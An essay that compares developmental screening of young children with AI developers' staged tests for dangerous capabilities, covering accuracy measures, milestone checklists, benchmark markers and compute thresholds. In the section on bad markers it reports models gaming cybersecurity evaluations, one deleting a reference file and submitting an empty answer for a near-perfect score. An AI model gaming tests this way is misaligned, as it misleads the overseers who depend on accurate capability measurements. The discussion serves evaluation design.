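# Screening children for developmental delay as a model for AI capability thresholds

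## How children are screened and how AI models are tested in stages

Developmental screening means giving every young child a short, standardised test at set ages to find those who need a specialist's examination. The test looks for signs of developmental delay, which Koopman, Fiore and Thiele (2025), in *Approach to Developmental Screening and Surveillance in Young Children*, define as slowness in reaching the skills expected at a given age. Clinicians call these skills milestones. Anyone can observe them, and most children reach them by a stated age; walking without help is one example. A delay may be a sign of an underlying disease. According to Koopman and colleagues, about 9% of children have a developmental disability, which tends to be chronic.

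The companies that build the most capable AI models have adopted a similar procedure. They run quick, largely automated tests on a model to help decide whether experts should examine it for abilities that could do severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, the first company piloted a policy of this kind in September 2023.

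Paediatricians have been testing in stages for longer than AI developers have, and researchers have followed thousands of screened children for years to see how often the screen was right. That record is the reason for comparing the two practices. The comparison has to combine paediatric research and guidance with AI companies' policies and evaluators' reports, which are separate literatures.

### Surveillance, screening and evaluation

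The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) published Lipkin and Macias's clinical report *Promoting Optimal Development* in January 2020. It describes the American system and distinguishes three activities that people conflate in everyday speech.

Developmental surveillance is the ongoing monitoring a clinician does at every routine check-up. The clinician asks about the parents' concerns, keeps a history of the child's development, observes the child, notes strengths and risks (such as premature birth or poverty), records all of this, and exchanges information with others who know the child, such as nursery staff. Milestones are used mainly for surveillance. In *Overview of Developmental Surveillance and Screening*, a short AAP explainer from 2023, Whitaker recommends the milestone checklists of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as an aid to surveillance. *Evidence-Informed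 Milestones for Developmental Surveillance Tools* presents revised checklists for the same use and to help judge when a child needs an extra screen. Completing a milestone checklist is therefore not screening, and the AAP warns on its overview page that surveillance should not replace a validated test.

The second layer, screening, exists because physicians who relied on clinical judgement alone detected developmental disorders at low rates in several studies cited by Lipkin and Macias. A screen is a quick, standardised test given to every child, whether or not anybody is worried. Usually a parent fills in a questionnaire, office staff score it and the clinician interprets the score. The AAP recommends a general developmental screen at 9, 18 and 30 months and a separate autism screen at 18 and 24 months. Whitaker names two commonly used screens, the Ages and Stages Questionnaire for general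 development and the Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers (M-CHAT) for autism.

The screening ages depend on what a test can detect. At 9 months the clinician can check movement, sight and hearing, while communication is only beginning to emerge. By 18 months, delays in language and fine movement are often evident, as are early signs of autism. A second autism screen at 24 months gives another chance to find those signs. The 30-month screen can reveal subtler delays in movement, language and thinking. A concern from a parent or a professional justifies an extra screen between these ages, and a child who misses a scheduled screen should get it at the next opportunity. Lipkin and Macias call for close surveillance at the visit just before school, at age 4 or 5, but not a universal screen, because they find little strong evidence to validate one.

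Developmental screening is meant to be universal, but in AAP surveys of paediatricians, the screening rate was 23% in 2002, 45% in 2009 and 63% in 2016. Paediatricians reported lack of time and inadequate payment as barriers.

The third layer is evaluation, the full assessment that follows a positive screen. In the medical part, doctors look for a cause. They test the child's hearing, check vision, review the family history and, where they suspect a broad delay or intellectual disability, order genetic tests. In the developmental part, specialists work out which disorder the child has, if any, and this may take several visits. A child does not need a diagnosis to enter an early intervention programme, which offers therapy and family support.

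A positive screen does not establish what condition a child has, or whether the child has one at all. *Failure points in the early autism identification pathway* (Kurmashev and Karaieva, 2026) reviews screening results from ordinary clinics. In one primary care network of 25,999 toddlers, only 14.6% of those who screened positive on a version of the M-CHAT were later diagnosed with autism. About 61% of all the toddlers later diagnosed had screened negative.

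Figures like the second are why the AAP procedure allows a child who passes the screen to still get a full assessment, a provision that anyone copying the procedure could easily leave out. If a child passes but the parent or clinician is still uneasy, the clinician records the concern and books an early return visit. A serious enough concern justifies a direct referral, whatever the questionnaire showed.

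The report itself has probably expired, but its screening schedule is still current. AAP clinical reports expire automatically five years after publication unless the academy reaffirms, revises or retires them first. This report reached that limit in January 2025, and the academy does not appear to have announced any of the three. AAP's *Developmental Screening*, a web page last updated in May 2026, still includes the autism screens at 18 and 24 months and the referral for diagnostic evaluation when a screen or surveillance finds an increased risk. *Screening for developmental delay at 18 months using the Infant Toddler Checklist* (Borkhoff, Imsirovic and colleagues, 2025) gives 9, 18, 24 and 30 months as the AAP's recommended ages, and Kurmashev and Karaieva (August 2026) treat the division into surveillance, screening and evaluation as current guidance. The academy also added to the system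 in August 2025, when it issued new recommendations on mental, emotional and behavioural problems, beginning with a check on caregivers for postpartum depression in the baby's first month (HealthDay, *AAP updates screening guidance for child mental health behavioral problems*, 2025).

Other countries use different schedules. Borkhoff and colleagues note that the Canadian Paediatric Society recommends a single screen, at 18 months, and that the British programme has one at 2 years. Whether screening helps children with no apparent problem is also disputed.

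### What the accuracy figures mean

A screen produces a score, and the cut-off is the score at which the result counts as positive. A few quantities describe how the test performs at a given cut-off.

Suppose 1,000 children take a test and 100 of them are delayed. The base rate, meaning how common the condition is among those screened, is 10%. The test flags 80 of the 100 delayed children, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 80%. It passes 810 of the 900 children who are not delayed, so its specificity, the share of non-cases it passes, is 90%. The 20 delayed children it missed are false negatives, and the 90 children it wrongly flagged are false positives. Of the 170 children flagged in total, 80 are delayed, so the positive predictive value, the share of flagged children who are true cases, is 47%.

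That last figure is the one a parent with a positive result would want, and it depends on the base rate as much as on the test. Keep the test exactly as it is and make delay ten times rarer. Now 10 children in 1,000 are delayed and the test flags 8 of them. It also flags a tenth of the other 990, which is 99 children. Only 8 of the 107 positives are real, about 7%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

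When the condition is rare, the false positives in the second half of the denominator far outnumber the true positives, so improving a test's specificity can raise its positive predictive value much more than improving its sensitivity. In the rarer case above, raising the sensitivity from 80% to 100% would lift the positive predictive value only from 7% to 9%, while raising the specificity from 90% to 99% would lift it to 45%.

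Real figures can look worse than either invented case. Borkhoff and colleagues followed 1,460 children in Toronto whose parents had filled in the Infant Toddler Checklist, a 24-item questionnaire, at the 18-month visit. They excluded children with a known delay or a condition affecting their development. Neither the parents nor the doctors learned the result, so it could not influence what they did next. The researchers then checked provincial health records covering an average of six and a half years per child. They counted a child as a true case if a doctor had billed for a neurodevelopmental consultation, an appointment of at least 90 minutes for complex conditions such as autism.

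| | Round numbers | Same test, rarer condition | Borkhoff and colleagues, Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children screened | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,460 |
| True cases | 100 | 10 | 38 |
| True cases flagged | 80 | 8 | 15 |
| True cases missed | 20 | 2 | 23 |
| Non-cases flagged | 90 | 99 | 145 |
| Base rate | 10% | 1% | 2.6% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 7% | 9% |

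The checklist missed more true cases than it caught. With only 38 cases, the estimate of its sensitivity is imprecise (95% confidence interval 24% to 57%), but even the top of that range is far below the 83% to 89% that the checklist's developers had reported for communication disorders in settings other than primary care. The two results are not fully comparable because the developers were looking for a different outcome.

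In the same study, 98.2% of the children who screened negative never had the consultation, but 97.4% of all the children never had it. A doctor who skipped the questionnaire and reassured every family would therefore have been right nearly as often. The checklist did separate higher-risk from lower-risk children, since 9.4% of those who screened positive later had the consultation, against 1.8% of those who screened negative. Even so, more than 90% of the children in each group never had it.

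A screen's measured accuracy also depends on who counts as a case. The base rate was 2.6% in Toronto, while Koopman and colleagues give 9% for developmental disabilities and the AAP's overview page gives one in six for children aged 3 to 17. These figures differ in what was counted and at what ages. Lipkin and Macias note that sensitivity, specificity and predictive value all vary with the clinical measure that researchers take as the truth. An accuracy percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the population screened and the definition of a case.

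### How a developer moves from quick tests to experts

AI developers start from the harm and work backwards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) contains a set of "critical capability levels", Google's term for capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. To find one, Google's staff trace the main foreseeable ways a model could cause such harm, then identify the minimum set of abilities it would need. A typical threshold, from the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

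A threshold ties a measured ability to a duty. The developer names the ability in advance and commits to stronger protections once a model has it. The two main kinds are security, to prevent theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and deployment safeguards, to keep users from drawing on the dangerous ability. In OpenAI's policy, the duty rises with the level. At the "High" threshold, safeguards must be in place before release. At "Critical", they are required while the model is still under development, whether or not the company plans to release it. It helps to settle these requirements in advance, because otherwise the developer would be arguing about them with a finished product ready to release.

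METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies that existed in December 2025; the exceptions were Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Nine policies also had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. The thresholds most often concerned biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Regulators have since adopted the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

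Under Google's policy, a new frontier model gets a thorough test, called a "critical capability assessment", before its first release outside the company, whereas paediatric screening starts with a quick test. Google may make an exception for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers. Later versions of the model get a quick check first. After each round of post-training (the later stage of training, which adapts a model for use), staff look at the new version's origin, size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks to judge whether it has meaningfully new or stronger abilities than the last version that went through the full procedure. They may also run light versions of the dangerous-capability tests, including automated benchmarks, to confirm that it remains below the thresholds. Google carries out another critical capability assessment if the model's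 abilities have grown and the growth could materially undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It may use the same quick check on models that are not at the frontier.

The assessment centers on "early warning evaluations", tests that Google builds around specific threats. Testers give the model extra software and computing time to see what it can do at its best, a practice called elicitation. As a second check within the assessment, Google sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level. A model should reach this threshold before it can reach the critical level unnoticed between two assessments.

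When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google's own experts, with outside experts as needed, judge how close it is to the capability threshold and what risk it poses. Their analysis informs a response plan, which usually centres on safeguards. If the model is still far from the capability threshold and the risk is acceptable, the alert is equivalent to a false positive in paediatric screening, and the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Google concedes that the science is still developing and that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

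Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels", which cover significant risks that could arise below the critical levels. Google tests for these too, but its response to them is proportionately lighter.

Google's quick check on later versions most resembles a screen in the AAP system, and the experts' analysis most resembles a diagnostic evaluation. The early warning evaluations fall somewhere between, as a second and much more demanding screen. Google's monitoring after release and the outside evaluations it reviews roughly correspond to surveillance. The larger difference is that paediatricians give the quick test to every child because sending them all to a specialist would cost too much, while Google starts each new frontier model with the full assessment and uses the quick test to decide which of its successors can skip a repeat.

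### A skill that is missing and a skill that has arrived

A child screens positive by not doing something that most children of that age can do, whereas an AI model screens positive by doing something its developers had hoped it could not yet do, or at least not without safeguards in place. The concern in AI testing is therefore a high score rather than a low one.

The standard of comparison differs too. The Infant Toddler Checklist's cut-off is the tenth percentile for each month of age, so a child's result depends on how other children of that age perform. A capability threshold stays the same however other models perform. Google derives it from what a person would need to do severe harm, so a model that reaches it is a true case even if every rival model has reached it too.

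The same accuracy terms apply to AI testing if a "case" means a model with the dangerous ability rather than a child with a delay. Sensitivity is then the share of these models that the test flags, and a false negative is a model that has the ability but passes as safe. Poor performance on the day can therefore produce a false positive for a tired child, who is referred unnecessarily, but a false negative for a model, which does not get the closer examination it needs.

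## Choosing which skills to test

The designer of a staged assessment first has to decide which skills to test. Establishing a disability or a dangerous ability directly takes a lot of work, so the designer looks for markers, which are easily observed skills that predict it. Paediatricians use developmental milestones as markers. AI developers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

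### How the CDC and the AAP rebuilt the checklists

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) produced its first milestone checklists in 2004, adapting the items from a parenting handbook. The items rested mainly on clinical opinion, which was normal. According to *Evidence-Informed Milestones for Developmental Surveillance Tools*, published lists typically cite no sources, disagree with each other about ages, or give the average age at which children reach a skill. The average age is a poor guide to when to worry because about half of all children have not reached the skill by then. In CDC focus groups, parents of children with disabilities reported that advice to wait had delayed identification of those disabilities.

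The CDC therefore funded the AAP to convene eight specialists, who did most of their work in 2019 and published in March 2022. They first agreed unanimously on 11 criteria. A milestone goes on the checklist for the age by which at least 75% of children should show it. Families of different backgrounds should find it easy to observe, and a parent should be able to answer "yes", "not yet" or "not sure". The wording should be plain and avoid vague terms such as "may" and "begins". The checklists group milestones by area of development, show skills progressing with age where possible, and never repeat an item. They also include open-ended questions and advice on encouraging development and responding to concerns. The specialists dropped the separate lists of "warning signs", reasoning that missing something most children can do is already a warning.

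The rule about vague wording could also change an item's age. "Begins to pass things from one hand to another", an item for 6 months, became "Moves things from one hand to her other hand", an item for 9 months.

The next step was a literature search for normative data, meaning measurements of the ages at which groups of children show a skill. The search returned 1,027 articles, of which 34 were usable. Only 24 of those contained normative data, and the other ten contained published clinical opinion. The specialists considered milestones with normative data first, then items from existing screening and diagnostic tests, then opinion, and kept only what all eight accepted. The new checklists have 159 milestones, down from 216, and 65 of them are new. About a third of the 94 kept from the old checklists moved to a different age, usually an older one.

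Of the 159 milestones, 127 (about 80%) had normative data, though for 32 of these the data came from a single source. One item, "Sings, dances, or acts for you", had no published support and stayed in on the specialists' opinion alone. The evidence was also very uneven across areas of development:

| Area | Milestones | With no more than one source of normative data | With three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
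| Social and emotional | 42 | 25 (60%) | 8 (19%) |
| Cognitive | 33 | 19 (58%) | 8 (24%) |
| Language | 40 | 11 (28%) | 21 (53%) |
| Movement | 44 | 10 (23%) | 30 (68%) |

Researchers have far more data on when children walk than on when they recognize that somebody else is upset. This is awkward because social and cognitive milestones are the ones that help clinicians notice autism and intellectual disability. Even the social milestones that did have supporting data were often about self-help, such as holding out hands for washing, rather than engaging with other people or managing emotions.

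The 80% figure describes how much research supports the ages assigned to the milestones, not how many delayed children the checklists would find. The checklists are aids to surveillance rather than validated screens, and they do not sort children by risk. When they came out, nobody had tested whether they lead to the right extra screens or to earlier identification. None of the 11 criteria requires evidence that missing a milestone predicts a disorder.

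### Markers for AI models

AI developers have no population of healthy models whose progress they can chart, so they work backwards from a harm, as Google does. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) adds an earlier step, in which the designer identifies the decision the test will inform. The designer then looks for the abilities that would make a critical difference to a particular attacker and sets a threshold for each.

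The running example concerns software developers who work at a power plant or similar facility and might attack it from inside. General programming skill is a useless marker here because these attackers already have it. So is skill at researching the target from outside. They may lack the ability to move between machines on the network unnoticed, so that is the skill to test. The designer would choose different markers for a different attacker.

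Gekker and colleagues want the resulting threshold to be easy to measure, strongly tied to the threat, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has reached it. The CDC's specialists also wanted skills that were easy to observe and gave clear answers. The tie to the threat is an additional requirement, and the hardest to meet, because nobody can follow up a thousand models to see which ones contributed to an attack.

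METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for developers whose models lag well behind the leaders. It has two sets of easy-to-run markers. The first covers general capability, with example benchmarks for question answering (MMLU and SimpleQA), mathematics (MATH) and programming (HumanEval). The second set, the "pre-hazard" markers, is closer to the dangerous abilities: questions about biological laboratory protocols, a test of finding security flaws in code, and harder programming problems as a marker for automating AI research. The developer sets a threshold score for each benchmark. If a model scores below every threshold and has had no special training on chemical or biological data, the policy treats it as safe to develop and release with respect to catastrophic risk. A model that reaches any threshold gets the full assessment.

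METR presents the benchmarks as examples and concedes that they are "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities". The template's reference scores for ProtocolQA, one of the laboratory tests, are 79% for human experts, 73% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57% for its older GPT-4o. A model could match the experts on such a test and still be unable to help anyone make a weapon, which is acceptable for a screen. For the full assessment too, METR recommends tasks that seem prerequisite to the dangerous ability, so that a model that fails them very likely lacks it, while one that passes needs more testing. Testing a good prerequisite therefore gives a test high sensitivity but often lowers its specificity.

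Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) applied the same reasoning to AI research. The May 2025 version had two capability thresholds in this area. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Because both would be laborious to test, Anthropic ruled them out for any model that could not complete a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks on its own. Once a model passed this checkpoint, the company committed to begin testing for the thresholds themselves and to aim to have stronger security in place or nearly in place. It also considered the checkpoint relevant to other worrying abilities, such as autonomous replication.

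### Whether skills arrive in a regular order

The checkpoint only works if models gain skills in a fairly regular order. If a model could automate research before it could reliably finish an afternoon's worth of programming, the checkpoint would wrongly clear it.

The assumption that skills develop in a fixed order seems natural for children, and the CDC's specialists gave walking as an example of a skill whose earlier stages lay the foundation for later ones. But normative data mostly give an age for each milestone separately. If most children do one thing by 9 months and another by 15, some may still do them in the opposite order. The checklists average 13 items across four areas of development, which makes them less dependent on order, since a clinician never has to infer a child's speech from the child's walking.

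The assumption is more doubtful for AI models, at least if the expected order is the human one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question began as a "seed" or is a variant of one. A seed had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and startling for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four tries. The questions come in families of four close variants, so the researchers could distinguish a model that can solve a problem from one that solves it reliably.

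The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success in four tries was enough. They averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and across the variants. Among all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and the strict standard ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues note that during the same period models were winning gold medals at the world finals of university programming and contributing to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A child would learn to count mugs years before being able to do either.

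This is good evidence that model profiles are uneven, but weaker evidence against markers than it first appears. The researchers selected questions that models had failed, so the results cannot show how common such gaps are. The 100% figure also implies that the best models have these elementary skills but use them unreliably. A test for dangerous ability needs to measure what a model can do at its best, since a malicious user can try again. A screen may therefore need more than one try per question.

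*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) is more troubling for anyone who chooses prerequisites by intuition. It tested six leading models on 85 visual problems, including counting the loops in a tangle or the regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% despite its strong results in coding and reasoning. If a designer had assumed that a model must be able to count loops before it can do a programmer's work, the resulting screen would have passed nearly every model as harmless. The six models also had little overlap in which problems they solved, but each solved nine at most, so a fair amount of that would be due to chance.

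General ability, however, still predicts most specific abilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigns each model one overall capability score, and these scores predict results on individual benchmarks well, with limited exceptions. The paper cites an analysis in which two components explained most of the variation: general capability, and a profile of strong coding with poor vision and mathematics that is common in Anthropic's Claude models.

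Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, reached a similar result by a different method. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two "reasoning" benchmarks often agreed with each other no more than they did with a "knowledge" benchmark, which casts doubt on whether the labels describe separate abilities. The result supports inexpensive screening, however, because a general benchmark carries much of the information in a specialised one.

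How far this applies to the leading models is less certain. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion weights, so the large ones will tend to beat the small ones at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size would predict vocabulary quite well among children aged one to five, but hardly at all among three-year-olds. A developer comparing its new model with its last one is also working within a narrow range. Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject, such as bias, often correlated weakly with each other. Most of these benchmarks measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do, but it would be rash to let one of them stand for the rest.

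Models may also have a partly regular order of their own. *CogGym* (2026) compares models' judgements with people's across many published psychology experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from rival companies, tended to do well or badly on the same experiments, with some notable exceptions. So tasks that are hard for one model are often hard for another, even when people would find them easy.

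If that is right, designers should choose markers by the order in which earlier models acquired skills, rather than by their own sense of what is basic. They should also cover several areas separately, as the CDC's specialists did. METR's template does this by letting any one benchmark trigger the full assessment, which produces some false positives. It also sensibly excludes models with special biological training, since such a model could have a mediocre general score but dangerous skills in its speciality.

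### Mitchell's principles for testing unfamiliar minds

Psychologists have long had to work out what babies and animals can do without being able to ask them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a keynote lecture at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, that AI researchers should borrow their methods. The essay offers six principles:

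1. Be aware of the tendency to see human qualities in things that are not human.
2. Be sceptical of any hypothesis, including one's own, and design control experiments for other explanations.
3. Vary the test items, to see whether the skill survives changes that should not matter.
4. Be curious about how the subject produces its answers.
5. Distinguish competence, having a skill, from performance, showing it on a given task.
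6. Analyse failures, and take negative results seriously.

The second is the most important in Mitchell's view and the one AI researchers most neglect. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A committee concluded that the ability was genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed if he could not see the questioner's face or if the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been stopping when he saw tiny changes in the questioner's expression.

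A more recent case involves the kind of social skill that the CDC's specialists found hard to document. In 2007, researchers reported that infants who had watched a puppet show preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who pushed it down. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to other scenes, infants preferred whichever character appeared in those scenes. The original team disputed this. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. This much doubt about one marker took 17 years to emerge, while AI developers change their models every few months.

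Mitchell's own group studied the fourth and fifth principles with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The researchers asked three AI models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. When the models' grids were right, the stated rule was the intended one only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the remaining cases, the models had relied on a wrong rule or an accidental feature, such as the numbers used to encode the colours. When the models received the puzzles as images, they sometimes stated the right rule but could not carry it out, because they had misjudged something like the size of the grid.

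So the same puzzles can overstate or understate a skill. Mitchell is mainly worried about overstatement, since companies make sweeping claims from benchmark scores. In a safety screen, understatement is the worse error because it produces false negatives, and how the model got its answer matters less. A shortcut that works only on the test produces a false positive, but one that also works in a real laboratory is a dangerous ability, even if the model has little understanding of the task.

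### How a bad marker shows itself

Markers wear out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are close to the highest anyone has achieved and too close together to tell apart. They measure this by comparing the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

saturation index = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) ÷ standard error of the difference

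The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks to zero. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, the standard error uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so a benchmark with 10,000 questions counts as having 100. If the best model on that benchmark scores 92% and the fifth scores 90%, the standard error is about 4 points, *R* is about 0.5 and the index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. If the fifth model scores 80% instead, the index falls to 0.002. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks in the study were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, but having experts curate them seemed to help.

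Two of the general markers in METR's template, HumanEval and MMLU, have this problem. Akhtar and colleagues name HumanEval as an example of rapid saturation, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) cites scores above 90% on MMLU as a reason for creating harder tests. Both markers can still be useful to the developers the template is for, because a test on which all the leaders score 90% can show that a model scoring 60% is far behind them. Sitting up is similarly an informative milestone at 9 months but not at 4 years. For a company at the frontier, however, a saturated marker flags every new model, so it has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, and it no longer reduces the number of full assessments.

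A model can also succeed on the marker without having the feared skill. Gekker and colleagues collected several examples from cybersecurity. In one, a model that had to extract hidden text from a file wrote out a command and its correct output without running the command, which meant that it had seen the solution in training. In another, the score depended on producing the same content as a certain file, and the model got a nearly perfect score by deleting the file and submitting an empty answer. The designers' choice of tasks was also a problem, because several teams had used tasks from a student security competition, some of which are general computer science puzzles, such as finding a way through a maze.

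Reading the transcripts would catch the first two, and an expert in the field could catch the third. Desai and colleagues offer a statistical check for cases that look fine on reading. They check whether a benchmark's ranking of models agrees more with other benchmarks on the same subject or with benchmarks on a rival subject. By this measure, BBQ-accuracy, often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model, agrees more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. A developer could do the same with its biology or cybersecurity markers. If a marker agrees with general knowledge tests as closely as with other tests of the dangerous field, it may still work as a general marker, but the developer should not count it as separate evidence about weapons.

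## Finding something to stand in for a child's age

Nearly every healthy child eventually does everything on the CDC's checklists, so a parent's answer of "not yet" is informative only when combined with the child's age. AI models have no age in this sense, so a designer who wants to use milestones for them needs a substitute.

### What age gives a paediatrician

All children age at the same rate, and nobody can speed it up. Because there are millions of nine-month-olds, researchers can measure a few thousand of them and work out what is usual at that age. The clinician also sees the same child at 9 and 18 months, so the second result adds to the first.

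Even age needs correcting when a baby is born early. A baby born twelve weeks early has had twelve weeks less to develop than a full-term baby born on the same day, so clinicians subtract those weeks to get a "corrected age". Nine months after birth, this baby has a corrected age of about six months, and the parents should use the six-month questionnaire. The nine-month one would flag many premature babies just for being born early. The correction matters less as the child grows, since twelve weeks is almost a third of a nine-month-old's life but less than 5% of a five-year-old's. Clinicians usually stop correcting at about age two.

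Norms also have to come from children similar to those being screened. The normal range is wide even among healthy children. In a World Health Organization (WHO) study of healthy children in five countries, all but the earliest and latest 1% first walked alone between about 8 and 18 months. Customs also affect when children reach milestones. Babies who sleep on their backs, as doctors have advised since the early 1990s, tend to crawl a little later than babies who sleep on their fronts, but are no worse off. *Developmental screening tools for identification of children with developmental difficulties* (Cibralic, Hawker and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 52 studies from high-income countries and concluded that the accuracy of screens varies across cultures and countries. Of those studies, 22 were American and several countries had only one, so a clinician outside the United States may have little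 local evidence on whether a cut-off suits their patients.

Growth charts make the fullest use of age. A chart plots a child's weight, height or head size against age, over a set of curves called centiles. A quarter of children weigh less than the 25th centile for their age. One measurement reveals little, because small parents tend to have small children. But after the first months most children stay fairly close to one centile, so a shift away from it can be a sign of illness even while every measurement is still within the normal range. In England, the guideline body NICE suggests being concerned when an infant of average birth weight drops across two or more spaces between centile lines, though one is enough for a baby born very light. Moving up across centiles can also be a warning sign, since a head that grows too fast can mean fluid on the brain, and a sudden gain in height can mean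 early puberty.

Growth charts are based on different definitions of normal. The WHO built its 2006 standards from breastfed children of non-smoking mothers because it wanted to show how children should grow, whereas the CDC's 2000 charts show how American children actually grew. When a whole population gets heavier, a chart that only describes that population makes the extra weight look normal.

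### Training compute and the European presumption

The obvious candidate to stand in for age is a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A developer can count these operations without testing the model, and models trained with more of them are generally more capable.

These advantages also appeal to lawmakers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model for severe risks, reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It can try to rebut the presumption with evidence about its model. The threshold works as a screen, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below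 it, much as a worried paediatrician can refer a child who passed the questionnaire.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The Act lets the Commission change the figure as algorithms and hardware improve, but it does not appear to have done so.

The line of 10²⁵ operations no longer separates one frontier model from another. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that much compute to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and developers have scaled up a great deal since. The line also misses more capable models as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient every year, then after two years a developer can match a model that used 10²⁵ operations with a ninth of the compute, about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, and the new model falls below the line. A developer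 can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which gives it skills it would not otherwise have learned with so little compute.

### Effective compute

Effective compute accounts for better methods by multiplying growth in training compute by growth in efficiency. If a developer uses three times as much training compute as last year and its methods are three times as efficient, effective compute has grown ninefold.

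Paediatrics has a similar measure called "bone age", the maturity of a child's skeleton, which a doctor can estimate from an X-ray of the hand. An eight-year-old who starts puberty early may have a bone age of eleven. Bone age then predicts the child's remaining growth better than actual age does.

Doctors can read bone age from an X-ray without knowing the child's height, but efficiency gains are harder to separate from the performance they are supposed to explain, because researchers normally infer them from models' test results. Anthropic's May 2025 policy applied the measure to automated tests in risk-relevant areas, and a four-fold rise was one trigger for a full assessment. Used this way, the measure partly reflects ability and shares the faults of those tests, including saturation. Because it is a single number, it also cannot show whether the compute went into general ability or into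 a speciality such as biology.

### Calendar time and the last model assessed

Calendar time is the simplest substitute and needs no tests. A finished model's weights don't change after release, but the people using it find better prompts, build better tools and devise better ways to train it further. Anthropic wanted to capture these improvements when it made six months' accumulation of them a second trigger. It explained that it used calendar time because it had no metric that could estimate their effect more precisely. The weakness is that the amount of improvement in six months depends on how fast the field is moving.

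A developer can avoid clocks by comparing a new model with the last one that had a full assessment. Anthropic's 2025 policy used this comparison, and Google's quick check does too. The developer doesn't need a population of other models, and the reference model is one that experts have examined closely. The comparison also catches gradual change, provided the reference model stays the same. If each of six successive versions is 30% stronger than the one before, no single step looks alarming, but the sixth is nearly five times as strong as the model the experts examined.

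Comparing a new model with an older one is more like comparing a child with an older sibling than with the same child at an earlier visit. If the experts misjudged the older model, their mistake carries over to every successor that passes the check because it resembles that model.

### Scales borrowed from people

Some developers compare models with people instead. METR's template policy, for instance, gives the human expert score on a test of laboratory protocols. Such a score is easier to connect to a harm than a count of operations, since it suggests whose help a model might replace. But developers still have to choose which people to measure, and a model that matches people on one test may not match them at other tasks.

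People's abilities also change once they have AI to help them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explicitly addresses this in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, the standard would rise every time the specialists got better AI tools.

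METR's time horizon is the most developed scale of this kind. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Psychologists make a similar comparison when they report that a four-year-old has the vocabulary of a typical three-year-old. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no built-in maximum, and it can be compared across years. Among recent models, it has doubled every few months.

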